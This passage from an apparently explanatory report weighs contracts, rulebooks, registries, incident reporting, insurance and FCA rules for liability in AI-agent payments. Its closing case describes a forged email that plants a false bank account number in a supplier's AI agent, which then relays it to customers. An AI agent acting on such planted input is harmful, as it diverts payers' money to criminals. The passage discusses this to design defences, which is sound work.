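Contracts are the quickest to arrange and can be very specific, but 100 companies would need 4,950 of them (100 × 99 ÷ 2) if each pair required its own. A contract also binds only the companies that signed it, so it does not help a fund that loses EUR 4 billion and was not a party to it.

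A scheme rulebook binds all the scheme's members. In September 2026 the payments company GoCardless and the anti-poverty charity Trussell collected a donation through an AI agent. *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (GoCardless, 2026) calls it the UK's first live account-to-account payment made this way. The agent set up the donation by Direct Debit in a chat, and the donor confirmed it. The Direct Debit Guarantee covered the payment as it would any other Direct Debit, so if the charity or a bank made a mistake, the donor could get a refund before the charity and the bank settled the cost between them. The guarantee is less help to someone who confirms the wrong amount because the agent misunderstood them. GoCardless sells this kind of payment, and one successful test does not show how the scheme would handle disputes.

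Companies that write a rulebook may write it to suit themselves. Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO group working on agents' payments, according to Help Net Security, and people from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the one on authentication. These companies know the technology best, but banks and merchants that will bear losses under the rules should also want a say in writing them.

A registry could tell any counterparty whether an agent's mandate is still valid. EMVCo's proposed services would do something similar for consumers' card payments, and Blycha and colleagues' register would tie each agent to a legal person. But a mistake in a registry would affect everyone who relied on it. A criminal who changed one entry could deceive all of a supplier's customers.

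Incident reports can reveal a pattern that no single company would notice. The FCA confirmed in October 2026 that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. According to The Legal 500, Rusu called near-miss reporting for agents "a regulatory priority". But the rules apply to firms the FCA supervises, so a manufacturer that catches a false account number in time does not have to report it to the FCA. Warnings that reach other customers three months later also come too late to protect their money.

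Mondaq reports that the FCA advises firms to consider cyber insurance. Insurance pays for a loss without anyone proving which company caused it, but the insurer may refuse if the insured company skipped a check that the policy requires. Insurance also works best when losses are unrelated. If one faulty model caused losses at 500 insured companies on the same day, the insurers would have to pay for them all at once.

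Only a public authority could require all the banks in a market to follow the same rules and see their combined activity. The framework for agents that the FCA announced on 19 October is a step in that direction. The Paypers reports in *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* that the framework will cover execution, identity, authority and accountability, which are close to the four things a counterparty needs to know. It also reports that the FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms.

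The FCA has not yet said who would be liable under its framework. That is a question for the UK Treasury's consultation on payment services, which closed on 6 October, according to BCLP's *UK Payment Services Regulation* (2026). GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) reports that the government wants the consultation to lead to a "trust framework" that also covers agents' identity. It would make sense to decide liability and identity together, because a bank will check an agent's mandate more carefully if it has to pay when the mandate is false.

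### The changed bank details

In the EUR 480,000 case, most of the proofs would not have helped. The criminal's forged email planted the false account number in the supplier's own agent, so the message did come from the supplier, and a signature would have made the number look more trustworthy. The agent also had permission to send such messages, and nobody had suspended it.

The manufacturer could have learned more by asking who had approved the change. If the supplier's rules required its finance director to sign any new account number, the manufacturer's control system could have rejected the agent's message because it lacked that signature. The criminal would have had to deceive the director as well. A director can still sign something false, so the phone call is still worth making.

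The two companies could combine this signature with a contract clause that requires the director to confirm changes by phone. The clause could also delay the use of any new account number for five working days and require the supplier's system to notify a second person at the supplier. These measures would cause almost no trouble unless the supplier really has changed banks and needs its money quickly.

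A scheme in which the supplier collects the money, as in a direct debit, would remove the account number from the manufacturer's records, but few treasurers would let a supplier take EUR 480,000 from their account without approving it first. An insurer might cover part of the loss if the manufacturer had made the call. The FCA's framework probably would not apply directly, because the manufacturer is not a financial firm and pays in euros, but it could influence the checks that banks offer.

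A shared registry would be most useful when the same false account details reach many customers. Suppose the supplier's agent sends them to 30 companies on Monday, and one company discovers the fraud when it phones the supplier that afternoon. The supplier could suspend the new account number in the registry, and the other 29 companies' systems would block their payments at the next check. With only separate contracts, the supplier would have to reach 29 payables departments before Wednesday's payment runs.
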